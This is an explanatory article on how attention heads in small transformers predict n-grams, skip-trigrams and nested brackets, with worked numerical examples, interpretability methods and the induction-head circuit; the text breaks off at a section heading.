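# How attention heads in small transformers predict n-grams, multigrams and nested brackets

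## Tokens, attention heads and bracket structure

A transformer is a type of neural network, introduced in 2017, that nearly all current AI assistants use. A transformer language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its characteristic part is the attention head, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Large models contain thousands of heads, along with other parts that are harder to analyse, so researchers studying how transformers make predictions often begin with very small ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96.

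Even small transformers can complete common phrases, repeat names from earlier in the text, and sometimes close the right bracket. Brackets are especially interesting because they nest, like clauses in sentences and blocks in computer programs, so a model that only looks up frequent phrases should eventually get them wrong.

### From text to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, punctuation marks and spaces. The way a word is cut can depend on whether a space precedes it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which becomes the single token " Ralph" after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Their vocabulary had about 50,000 entries. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning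 Coefficient*, used only about 5,000 for a two-layer model of ordinary text, so their tokenizer splits more words into fragments.

At each position the model outputs one number per vocabulary entry, the logit of that token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds by e, about 2.7.

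Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. At a single position the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Wang and colleagues average this over the positions in each text and then over n texts of K tokens each:

loss = −(1/n) Σ_texts (1/(K−1)) Σ_k log p(t_{k+1} | t_1 … t_k)

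The average loss over all tokens can hide a large change on rare ones. Suppose closing brackets make up one token in a hundred, and damaging the model cuts their probability from 0.5 to 0.01. The loss at those tokens rises by 3.9, but the average loss rises by only 0.04. Many experiments on brackets therefore measure the loss only at the brackets.

The model keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer computes a result from the stream and adds it back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits. The final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs, so researchers can examine each contribution separately.

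A standard transformer layer has a set of attention heads and a feed-forward block (MLP). The MLP processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. An attention-only transformer has no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues left them out partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs, and they call the omission a major weakness of their work. Attention-only models are easier to analyze, but findings about them may not hold for a full transformer.

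### One attention head in numbers

In the text "keep the dog", where the next word is "safe", a head computes its output at "dog". It multiplies the residual stream at "dog" by a learned matrix, W_Q, to get a query. It also multiplies the stream at "dog" and at each earlier position by two more matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key and a value for each position. It can't use later positions because they contain the answer. The calculation below uses invented numbers, with a query of (2, 1).

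| Token | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| the | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |

The score is the dot product of query and key; for "keep" it is 2×1 + 1×0 = 2. Real models also divide the score by the square root of the vectors' dimension, but the query here already includes that scaling. Softmax converts the three scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, which gives roughly (2.0, 0.5). A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this result back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream. If the first number contributes one-for-one to the logit of "safe", that logit rises by about 2 and the odds of "safe" go up about sevenfold.

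Elhage and colleagues point out that the calculation splits into two separable halves. The QK circuit, made up of W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, made up of W_V and W_O, determines what the head copies from there and how that changes the prediction. In a one-layer model, each circuit amounts to a large table of token pairs. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. A head in a later layer reads a stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads, so it can build on them, which is called composition.

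Pictures of attention show only the weights, not what each token contributes. In the example, "the" receives 9 per cent of the attention but contributes nothing because its value is zero. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

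### Adjacent tokens, gaps and repetition

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, such as "Barack Obama". A transformer with no attention layers has only the current token to predict from, so it can use only bigram statistics. An n-gram is a run of n adjacent tokens. "Chamber of Commerce" is a trigram (n = 3) if each word is one token. A skip n-gram has a gap between some of its tokens. For example, "from" becomes likely after "prevent", whatever words come between them.

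Wang and colleagues define a "multigram", a term they take from earlier research on text classification, as a common sequence of tokens that may or may not be adjacent. One of their examples is "more … than", where the small vocabulary splits "than" into "th" and "an". To predict "an" well, a model uses both the "th" just before it and a "more" that may be many tokens back. Most of the multigrams in their study are three or four tokens long.

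A stored n-gram is a phrase common across the language, and the model holds its statistics in its weights. Other patterns exist only in the current text, and the model picks these up from earlier in that text as in-context n-grams. For example, if a story introduces a character as "Marla Quent", then "Quent" is a good guess the next time "Marla" appears, even though the training data never contained the pair.

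In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained a simplified two-layer transformer on sequences in which some tokens followed bigram statistics shared across the whole dataset and others followed statistics specific to one sequence. The model learned the global bigrams quickly. It learned to use the sequence-specific ones more slowly, as it developed an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies what followed it.

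A single correct prediction rarely shows whether the model used statistics stored in its weights or the earlier context. In an article that has already named Barack Obama, both make "Obama" likely after "Barack". Invented names and random token sequences help distinguish the two sources, because the weights hold no statistics for them.

### Nested brackets

In the unfinished string "( a [ b ] c", the letters stand for ordinary text. The nesting depth at any position is the number of brackets opened but not yet closed. The stack is the list of those open brackets in the order they were opened. An opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and a closing bracket must match the top one, which it removes.

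| Position | Token | Depth | Stack (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | ( |
| 2 | a | 1 | ( |
| 3 | [ | 2 | ( [ |
| 4 | b | 2 | ( [ |
| 5 | ] | 1 | ( |
| 6 | c | 1 | ( |

After "c" the stack holds only "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". The most recent opening bracket in the string is "[", at position 3, but the "]" at position 5 has already closed it. A head that attends to the most recent opening bracket and predicts its partner would wrongly produce "]". The top of the stack determines which closing bracket is legal, but not whether one comes next, since another word or a new opening bracket could also follow "c".

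A model can get this string right without keeping a stack. Counting each type separately is enough, because one round bracket is open and no square bracket is, so the answer is ")". Counting fails on the pair "( a [ b" and "[ a ( b", where each string has one open bracket of each type but the first needs "]" and the second needs ")". The nearest-opener rule gets both right. A model can also combine the two shortcuts by picking the latest opener whose type still has an open bracket, which gives the right answer on all three strings. This combined rule fails on "( a [ b ( c ) d", where it picks the second "(", which is already closed, and predicts ")" instead of "]". A model's score on bracket matching therefore means little unless we know which strings the test contained.

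The set of all correctly nested bracket strings is a Dyck language. Dyck-2 has two types of bracket and Dyck-k has k types. Some studies also cap the nesting depth, so that a fixed amount of memory is enough to recognize the strings. Without its letters, the example becomes "( [ ]", which is the beginning of a Dyck-2 string. Theorists care about these languages because Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed in 1959 that every context-free language (roughly, one whose phrases can contain further phrases without limit) can be produced from a variant of Dyck-2 by filtering its strings with a finite-memory rule and then rewriting the symbols. Wang and colleagues extend the idea of a bracket to quotation marks and to paired expressions in English such as "neither … nor", where the first word requires the second.

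### Readable, necessary, sufficient

If a trained model predicts ")" after "( a [ b ] c", researchers can use several methods to find out how, and these methods support different claims.

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear classifier, that researchers train to read a variable from a network's internal vectors, such as the nesting depth from the residual stream at each position. If the probe succeeds, the depth is readable there, but the network may not use it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that refuse harmful requests. If a probe can predict a refusal from a layer's activity, the refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not yet show that the layer computes it.

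Complex probes are riskier than simple ones because a flexible classifier can learn to compute the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) repeats an early warning about this, and Barez and colleagues mention a demonstration that a sufficiently complex mapping can fit even a network with random weights. They also warn that a probe's failure does not show that the information is absent. One way to test whether a model uses the information is to erase what the probe found. If the probe detects a yes-or-no property along a direction w, researchers replace each internal vector h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

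Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on some other input. If the loss at closing brackets jumps, the component was necessary for that performance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If the loss doesn't jump, that is only weak evidence that the component was unnecessary, because some models have backup heads that become active when the main head is removed. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

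Activation patching is a more selective method, in which researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and copy a component's output from one run into the other. For example, the strings "( a [ b ] c" and "[ a ( b ) c" have the same letters and the same depth at every position, but the first must be closed with ")" and the second with "]". If copying a single head's output from the second run into the first shifts the prediction from ")" towards "]", that output carries the type of the open bracket, because a difference in depth cannot explain the shift.

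Copying activations from a corrupted run into a good run tests something different from copying them the other way. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit for the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron combines the two words and raises "Prize". Corrupting either the head or the neuron in a good run breaks the prediction, so both are necessary. In a corrupted run, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is sufficient only because its restored output already includes the head's contribution. If two heads can each do a job alone, restoring either one is enough, and corrupting only one changes nothing.

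Barez and colleagues use a stricter test of whether a whole circuit is sufficient, in which they corrupt everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. They say a proposed circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for agreement between tests. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and both effects should hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

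Path patching changes only what one component passes to another, such as what a first-layer head contributes to the input of one second-layer head. It can therefore show that the second head depends on the first, whereas ablating the first head would affect every component that uses its output. This can show only that the connection is necessary or sufficient for the tested inputs.

Masking an attention edge cuts the link between two positions within a head. Researchers set the score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used this method, which it called attention knockout, to trace where facts about a subject reach the end of a sentence. A drop in performance shows that the direct link was necessary. However, *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes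 that softmax redistributes the lost weight to the remaining positions. In the earlier example, masking the link from "dog" to "keep" raises the weight on "dog" from 0.24 to 0.73. The head's output changes from (2.0, 0.5) to about (0, 1.5), so the mask triples the second signal as well as removing the first.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) explains that early layers copy a token's content to the positions between it and the final position, where the final position can still read it after the direct link to the original token is removed. In "( a [ b ] c", a first-layer head could copy the "(" to the position of "a", and a second-layer head at "c" could read it from there. In a one-layer model, heads find only each token's own embedding at the other positions, so masking the link from "c" to "(" in every head removes all access to that bracket.

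## One layer of attention: bigrams and skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues first analyze a transformer with no layers, then one with a single layer of attention heads. In both cases, they multiply the weight matrices together to get tables indexed by tokens. These tables show which patterns each model can represent and which errors come with those patterns.

### The zero-layer model

A zero-layer model has only two matrices. The embedding W_E turns the current token into a residual-stream vector, and the unembedding W_U turns that vector into logits. If t is a column of zeros with a single 1 in the current token's place, then

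logits = W_U W_E t

The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Multiplying by t picks out the current token's column, so earlier tokens cannot affect the prediction. The model does best when each column matches the log-probabilities of what follows that token. If "of" follows "Chamber" four times as often as "music" does, their logits in the "Chamber" column should differ by ln 4, or about 1.4. The unembedding should not simply undo the embedding, because the model would then predict that every token repeats itself.

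A vocabulary of 50,000 gives the table 2.5 billion entries. A small model computes all of them through a residual stream that may have only a few hundred dimensions, so the table is a compressed approximation of the bigram statistics.

### Adding one layer of heads

Write x_i = W_E t_i for the vector at position i. Each head h takes a weighted sum over the positions j up to i and adds it to the stream:

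Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

Here A_ij is the head's attention weight from position i to position j. Multiplying the new stream by W_U and substituting W_E t for x gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_ij (W_U W_O W_V W_E) t_j

where every head has its own A, W_O and W_V. The first term is the zero-layer model again, which Elhage and colleagues call the direct path. The rest is one term per head. The attention weights come from a softmax over j of the scores

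t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j

These formulas leave out biases, normalisation and position.

Each bracketed product is a table of token pairs. The QK table has an entry for each pair of current token and earlier "source" token, which sets how strongly the current token attends to the source. The OV table has an entry for each pair of source token and possible next token, which sets how much attending to the source raises or lowers the prediction of that next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams of the form "source … current next". In the earlier example "keep the dog safe", the score of 2 between "dog" and "keep" is a QK entry, and the score of 3 between "keep" and "safe" is an OV entry.

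Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of trained models for large entries. One skip-trigram they found was "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most of the heads mainly copied. Attending to a token raised that token's logit, and the QK table restricted this to places where the token could plausibly come next. To measure copying, the researchers looked for groups of tokens that raise their own logits (positive eigenvalues of the OV table). By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did a significant amount of copying, though the researchers caution that the measure shows copying on average, not for every token. Some heads even copied a word that was split into tokens differently the second time. At the fragment "R", they attended to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

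A few heads attended mainly by position, for instance to the current token or the one before it. A head that attends to the previous token lets the model partly capture ordinary trigrams, but only by adding a table for (previous, next) to the direct path's table for (current, next). The model has no separate entry for each combination of three tokens.

Once heads are present, the direct path no longer has to hold the full bigram statistics, because the heads predict part of them. It often covers what general patterns miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One-layer transformers don't always learn bigrams, however. According to *Attention with Markov*, they often get stuck predicting each token's overall frequency, even when trained on sequences with pure bigram statistics.

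### Why "keep … in mind" brings "keep … in bay" with it

A skip-trigram involves three tokens, but each table covers only two. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head which raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Suppose "in" and "at" each put a weight of 0.8 on "keep", and the OV entries from "keep" to "mind" and "bay" are both 3.

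| Text so far | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| keep … at | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The odds of all four phrases rise by a factor of about 11. Lowering the weight from "in" to "keep" weakens "in mind" and "in bay" equally. Raising the OV entry for "mind" favours "mind" after both prepositions. The direct path could subtract 2.4 from the logit for "bay" after "in", but it would do so in every text, including one about a van parked in bay 4.

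A second head solves the problem if one head attends to "keep" only from "in" and writes "mind", while the other attends only from "at" and writes "bay". But common words begin many phrases, and *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes that this division fails when the skip-trigrams sharing a source token outnumber the heads. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like "keep … in bay" in trained heads. They think the factored tables probably still benefit the model overall.

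### Tokens compete for attention

The tables suggest that a one-layer model is a long list of skip-trigrams whose effects add up. Buck Shlegeris objected in 2023 that such a model can do more, because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. A token that draws attention therefore reduces the attention on other tokens, and this alone can change the prediction.

In the "keep" example, suppose the direct path adds 3 to the logit of "mind" after "in" and 3 to that of "bay" after "at". Suppose also that the head has an OV entry of −3 from "in" to "mind", another of −3 from "at" to "bay", and only zeros in the row for "keep". When "keep" is absent, the current token attends almost entirely to itself, so the head subtracts about 3 and cancels the direct path. When "keep" is present and takes 0.8 of the attention, the head subtracts only 0.6. This leaves "mind" about 2.4 higher after "in" and "bay"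 about 2.4 higher after "at", without raising the wrong word in either case. A single head can therefore produce both phrases without the errors, although its tables contain no link from "keep" to either word. Such weights are possible, but the errors that Elhage and colleagues found suggest that trained heads don't reliably learn them.

A list of skip-trigrams can't represent some patterns, because it only adds up separate contributions from earlier words. Suppose that the friend of an ally is good, the friend of a rival is bad, the enemy of an ally is bad and the enemy of a rival is good. At the word "is", the list gives each earlier word a fixed number of points towards "good" and away from "bad". The totals for friend + ally and enemy + rival must be positive, and those for friend + rival and enemy + ally must be negative. But the first two totals have the same sum as the last two, since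 each pair includes all four words once, and that sum can't be both positive and negative. A constant bonus for "good" after "is" doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to both sums.

Two heads in one layer can do this. The table gives each head's attention scores from "is" and its output when it attends to each word. Every other token has a score of −10.

| Source | Head A: score | Head A: writes | Head B: score | Head B: writes |
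|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| enemy | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| ally | 0 | good | 0 | bad |
| rival | 0 | bad | 0 | good |

"Enemy" takes nearly all of head A's attention, which switches that head off, so head B determines the prediction. "Friend" switches off head B in the same way. Someone who only added up the OV tables would conclude that "ally" and "rival" have no effect, because the two heads' entries cancel.

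Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, built on Shlegeris's argument by training models to read three names, such as "John Mary John", and output the one that appeared only once. A zero-layer model gave each of the six possible names an equal chance. A one-layer model with a single head narrowed the choice to the two names present but could not distinguish the correct one. With two heads, the model was always right. One head raised the scores of both names, while the other mostly raised the correct name's score and lowered the wrong one's, so their effects on the wrong name roughly cancelled out.

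A skip-trigram list that records position can solve this task by adding a point for each of the first two names and subtracting one for the third. Adhikari regards the task as beyond skip-trigram models, but that is true only of lists that ignore position. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the trained model needed competition between tokens. Adhikari also trained the model on all 60 possible sequences, so there were no unseen ones to test it on.

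The algebra still holds despite this objection. Elhage and colleagues mention in a note that an attention weight depends on all the tokens up to that point, and they describe recording a model's attention weights and then holding them fixed. With fixed weights, the logits are a sum of separate contributions from the tokens, and the OV table gives those contributions exactly. However, researchers can't tell what a token does from its own two table entries alone. They also need to know which other tokens usually appear with it, which means running the model on real text. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, but the comparison holds only while the attention weights are fixed.

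### What an exact n-gram table would require

An n-gram model predicts the next token from only the last n−1 tokens, with a separate set of probabilities for each combination of those tokens. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that a transformer can reproduce any such model exactly. Their most direct construction uses one layer with n−1 heads.

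1. Each head attends to exactly one of the last n−1 positions, counting the current one, and copies the token there.
2. The model places the copies side by side, in a vector with n−1 ones and zeros everywhere else.
3. A feed-forward block has one unit for each possible combination. The unit adds up its n−1 entries, subtracts n−2 and replaces any negative result with zero. It therefore outputs 1 if every token matches and 0 otherwise.
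4. The active unit selects a column of the output matrix, which holds the log-probabilities for that combination.

For a trigram, each unit subtracts 1. After "keep in", the unit for "keep in" computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while the unit for "keep at" computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The model can therefore raise the score of "mind" after "keep in" without changing the score of "bay". The feed-forward block supplies the three-way combination that the factored tables lack, but with a vocabulary of 5,000 it needs 25 million units for trigrams and 125 billion for 4-grams.

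Svete and Cotterell's second construction uses n−1 layers of one head each, and every layer copies information forward from the previous position. Their third needs only one head in one layer. It packs the recent tokens into the digits of a number, which a deeper feed-forward block then unpacks. The precision it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Because such different arrangements compute the same function, Svete and Cotterell warn that the positions a model's heads attend to don't reveal whether it has learned an n-gram table.

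All three constructions use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or splits it equally between ties. The n−1 heads also work with sparse attention, a smoother rule that can still give some positions exactly zero weight. Ordinary softmax gives every token some weight. Yang, Chiang and colleagues proved in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) that softmax can imitate the necessary look-back closely enough if the scores become sharper, or the position signals larger, as the text gets longer. Svete and Cotterell proved that suitable weights exist, but didn't study whether training would find them. They also don't expect trained models to use such sparse vectors.

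### What one layer can do with brackets

The bracket examples below are illustrations with chosen weights, not measurements from a trained model.

A single head can predict the closing bracket when no other bracket is nested inside the pair. In "( a b", the head attends from "b" to "(" and its OV table raises the logit of ")". In "[ a b", it raises the logit of "]" instead. The error with "keep" can't arise here, because the opening bracket alone determines the closing one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found a similar head in a model trained on computer code. That head closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it.

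In "( a ) b", this head would still attend to "(" and raise the score of ")", although the bracket is already closed. A head can avoid this by subtracting closing brackets from opening ones. If it attends equally to every position, with a value of +1 for "(", −1 for ")" and 0 for letters, its output is the nesting depth divided by the length of the text. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, gave this construction and found that small trained models computed nearly the same ratio. With one type of bracket, a positive output means that a bracket is open, which is enough to choose the closer. The exact depth is harder to recover, since depth 1 after 10 tokens and depth 10 after 100 both give 0.1.

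For two bracket types, the head can keep a separate total for each, but this counting shortcut fails on "( a [ b" and "[ a ( b". In both strings each type has a total of 1/4 and the current token is "b", so a model given only this information must make the same prediction for both, however large the feed-forward block that follows. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that a model using separate counts also accepts the crossed string "( [ ) ]". More broadly, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that if heads attend equally everywhere, the network must grow exponentially with the size of the task to retrieve a requested item from the text.

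One possible fix is to give recent tokens more weight. Each step back multiplies a token's weight by a factor r < 1, so the current token has weight 1, the one before it r, and the one before that r². A head does this if its attention scores fall by the same amount with each step. Each opener adds its weight to the total for its type, each closer subtracts its weight, and the model predicts the closer whose type has the higher total. The table uses r = 0.5 and omits the division by the sum of the weights, which doesn't affect which total is higher.

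| String | Correct closer | Round total | Square total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( a [ b | ] | 0.125 | 0.5 | ] |
| [ a ( b | ) | 0.5 | 0.125 | ) |
| ( a [ b ] c | ) | 0.031 | −0.375 | ) |
| ( a [ b ( c ) d | ] | −0.367 | 0.031 | ] |
| [ a ( b ( c ) d | ) | −0.344 | 0.008 | ] (wrong) |

Recency separates the two strings that counting could not. It also handles the fourth string, where the rule of picking the latest opener whose type is still open failed. It fails on the last string because a closer is always more recent than its opener, so the completed pair "( c )" leaves a negative remainder, which outweighs the round bracket that is still open.

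Choosing a different r doesn't help. For the last string, the round total minus the square total is

r⁵ + r³ − r − r⁷ = −r(1 − r²)²(1 + r²)

This is negative for every r between 0 and 1. At r = 1 it is zero, the same tie that plain counting gives. Shrinking the closers' values by r² would make "( c )" cancel exactly, but then a pair with three letters inside would leave a remainder and the same error would return. Weights that fall off in some other pattern can get this string right. They fail once the closed group of round brackets is long enough, because its negative remainder persists while the weights of the two open brackets further back become almost equal.

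Still, the weighted totals retain information that plain counts lose. If r is below 1/3, different bracket strings of the same length give different totals, much as different digits give different numbers. A complex enough feed-forward block could in principle decode the whole string from these totals, as in Svete and Cotterell's one-head construction, but longer strings would require more precision. An attention-only model has no such block and can only add the totals to the logits. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that even with nesting limited to depth 2, a one-layer transformer that recognises strings with two bracket types needs a width that grows in proportion to the string length.

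## Two heads in sequence: the induction circuit

If the name is invented, a one-layer model has little basis for predicting "Quent" after the text "Marla Quent met Marla". At the second "Marla", a head can attend to "Quent", but the vector there holds only that token's embedding and perhaps its position, with no record of the "Marla" just before it. The head may copy recent names in general, but it can't pick out the one that followed "Marla".

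A second layer solves the problem with two heads in sequence:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there. It writes the copy in different dimensions from the current token's own embedding, so later heads can tell the two apart.
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Marla" makes its query from "Marla" and its keys from the copies. The query matches the key at "Quent", where the copy is "Marla".
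3. The head's OV circuit copies the token at that position and raises the logit of "Quent".

The scores below are invented.

| Position | Token | Copy from the first layer | Score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marla | none | 0 |
| 2 | Quent | Marla | 5 |
| 3 | met | Quent | 0 |
| 4 | Marla | met | 0 |

Softmax puts 98 per cent of the attention on "Quent". In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same score would get only 13 per cent, because each of the many tokens that score zero still gets a little attention. A score of 10 would raise it to 96 per cent.

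The same weights work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. They also cause errors when the earlier continuation is wrong for the new context. In "[ x ] ( x", an induction head at the second "x" attends to "]" and raises its logit, although the next closing bracket must be ")". In "( x ) ( x", the head raises the logit of the correct closing bracket without having matched any brackets. A test of bracket matching therefore has to avoid repeated text or control for it.

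### Composition in the weight matrices

Write W_QK for W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV for W_O W_V, with a superscript for the layer. If the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back, the residual stream at position j after the first layer is

W_E t_j + W_OV¹ W_E t_{j−1}

ignoring the other heads. To get an attention score, the second-layer head multiplies the vector at the current position i, the matrix W_QK², and the vector at the source position j. Each vector has two parts, so the score is a sum of four terms.

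| Tokens compared | Matrix between them | Type |
|---|---|---|
| current, source | W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_E | no composition |
| current, the one before the source | W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E | K-composition |
| the one before the current, source | W_Eᵀ (W_OV¹)ᵀ W_QK² W_E | Q-composition |
| the one before the current, the one before the source | W_Eᵀ (W_OV¹)ᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E | both |

An induction head relies on K-composition. The matrix in that row has an entry for each pair of tokens, and the entries that pair a token with itself must be large. The head's OV table, W_U W_OV² W_E, must also raise the logit of whichever token the head attends to.

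In Q-composition, the earlier head's output instead changes the later head's query, which can then depend on more than the current token. V-composition changes what the later head copies without changing its attention scores. It adds the term W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E to the logits, weighted by the product of the two heads' attention matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads in sequence act as one head that copies from two positions back.

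### Measuring composition

Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly two heads can interact from their weights alone. For K-composition the score is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖_F / (‖W_QK²‖_F ‖W_OV¹‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK², and the score for V-composition replaces W_QK² with W_OV². The researchers then subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

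If each head used a single direction, the score would be the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction the first head writes and the direction the second reads. With more dimensions, the score is harder to interpret. Suppose two heads each use 64 dimensions of a 512-dimensional stream, all with equal strength. If the second head reads exactly what the first writes, the score is only 8/(8 × 8), or 0.125. Randomly chosen dimensions give about 0.044. If the heads share one dimension and the other 63 don't overlap, the score is 0.016, which is below the random level. Yet one dimension is enough to pass on whether an open bracket is round or square, so a low score does not rule out an important connection.

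A high score shows that the second head's weights pick up much of what the first head can write. But the first head may write nothing relevant on real text, or the connection may raise every attention score by the same amount, which softmax cancels out. Path patching can test whether the connection affects predictions.

Elhage and colleagues first reported that the only significant composition in their two-layer model was K-composition between one previous-token head and several induction heads. They later found that a bug had made their code compute a different quantity, which responded strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected composition scores kept the link to the previous-token head but showed more composition overall, including between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

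### The original evidence

The bug affected only that one diagram, and the case for induction heads had other support. When Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the token that had come after an earlier occurrence of the current one. They also checked the weights and found that in the induction heads, both the K-composition matrix and the OV table had mostly positive eigenvalues, as matching and copying require. They had chosen these heads for their high composition scores, but those scores measure norms, and a large norm doesn't make eigenvalues positive, so the check was not circular. V-composition mattered little, since removing all paths through two heads while holding the attention weights fixed barely changed the loss.

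Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra text. In models with at least two layers, this gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their gain stayed small.

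Individual predictions changed as the circuit would suggest. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models got better at finishing "The Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The timing alone could have another explanation, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps the models learned at that point to combine layers in general, and induction heads were only one result. Two interventions make the case stronger. In the first, the researchers let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

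new k_j = a k_j + (1 − a) k_{j−1}

Here a is a learned number between 0 and 1. This change supplies what the previous-token head normally provides, and one-layer models with it did develop in-context learning. In the second, they removed induction heads from trained models, and small attention-only models lost almost all their in-context learning. They did not run such ablations on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

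### Why one layer is not enough

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a one-layer model can solve the task on every sequence of n tokens only if its size grows at least in proportion to n. They define size as the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision. A two-layer model can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and precision that grows only like log n, as long as the vocabulary has at most n tokens.

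The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has k bits and Bob has the number of the bit he needs. Alice doesn't know Bob's number and can send only one message, so she must send at least k bits. Now write a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a symbol chosen by Bob. Bob's symbol is "?" before the bit he needs and 0 before the others, and a final "?" ends the sequence. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob needs the second bit, the sequence is

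0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

An induction head at the final "?" should attend to the token after the earlier "?" and output 0, which is the bit Bob needs.

In a one-layer model, the attention from the final "?" to one of Alice's bits depends only on the "?", the bit and their positions. Alice can therefore compute her share of each head's output without knowing Bob's symbols. She sends Bob the total weight on her positions and the weighted average of their values, which takes about mp bits per head. Bob adds his own share and finishes the calculation. The whole message has about hmp bits, so hmp can't be much smaller than k, which is about half of n.

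A feed-forward block after the attention layer doesn't help, since Bob can compute that too. A second attention layer helps because the vector it reads at each of Alice's bits already includes the preceding symbol, which is Bob's, so Alice can no longer work out her share alone.

The theorem describes how model size must scale with text length, and ordinary models are well above the limit. One layer with 8 heads, a width of 512 and 16-bit numbers has an hmp of about 65,000, far above the length of a 2,000-token text. The bound therefore doesn't explain why the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained failed to form induction heads, which remains a finding about training. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that the lower bound for one-layer models on bracket strings, mentioned earlier, rests on a similar argument.

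### When induction heads form

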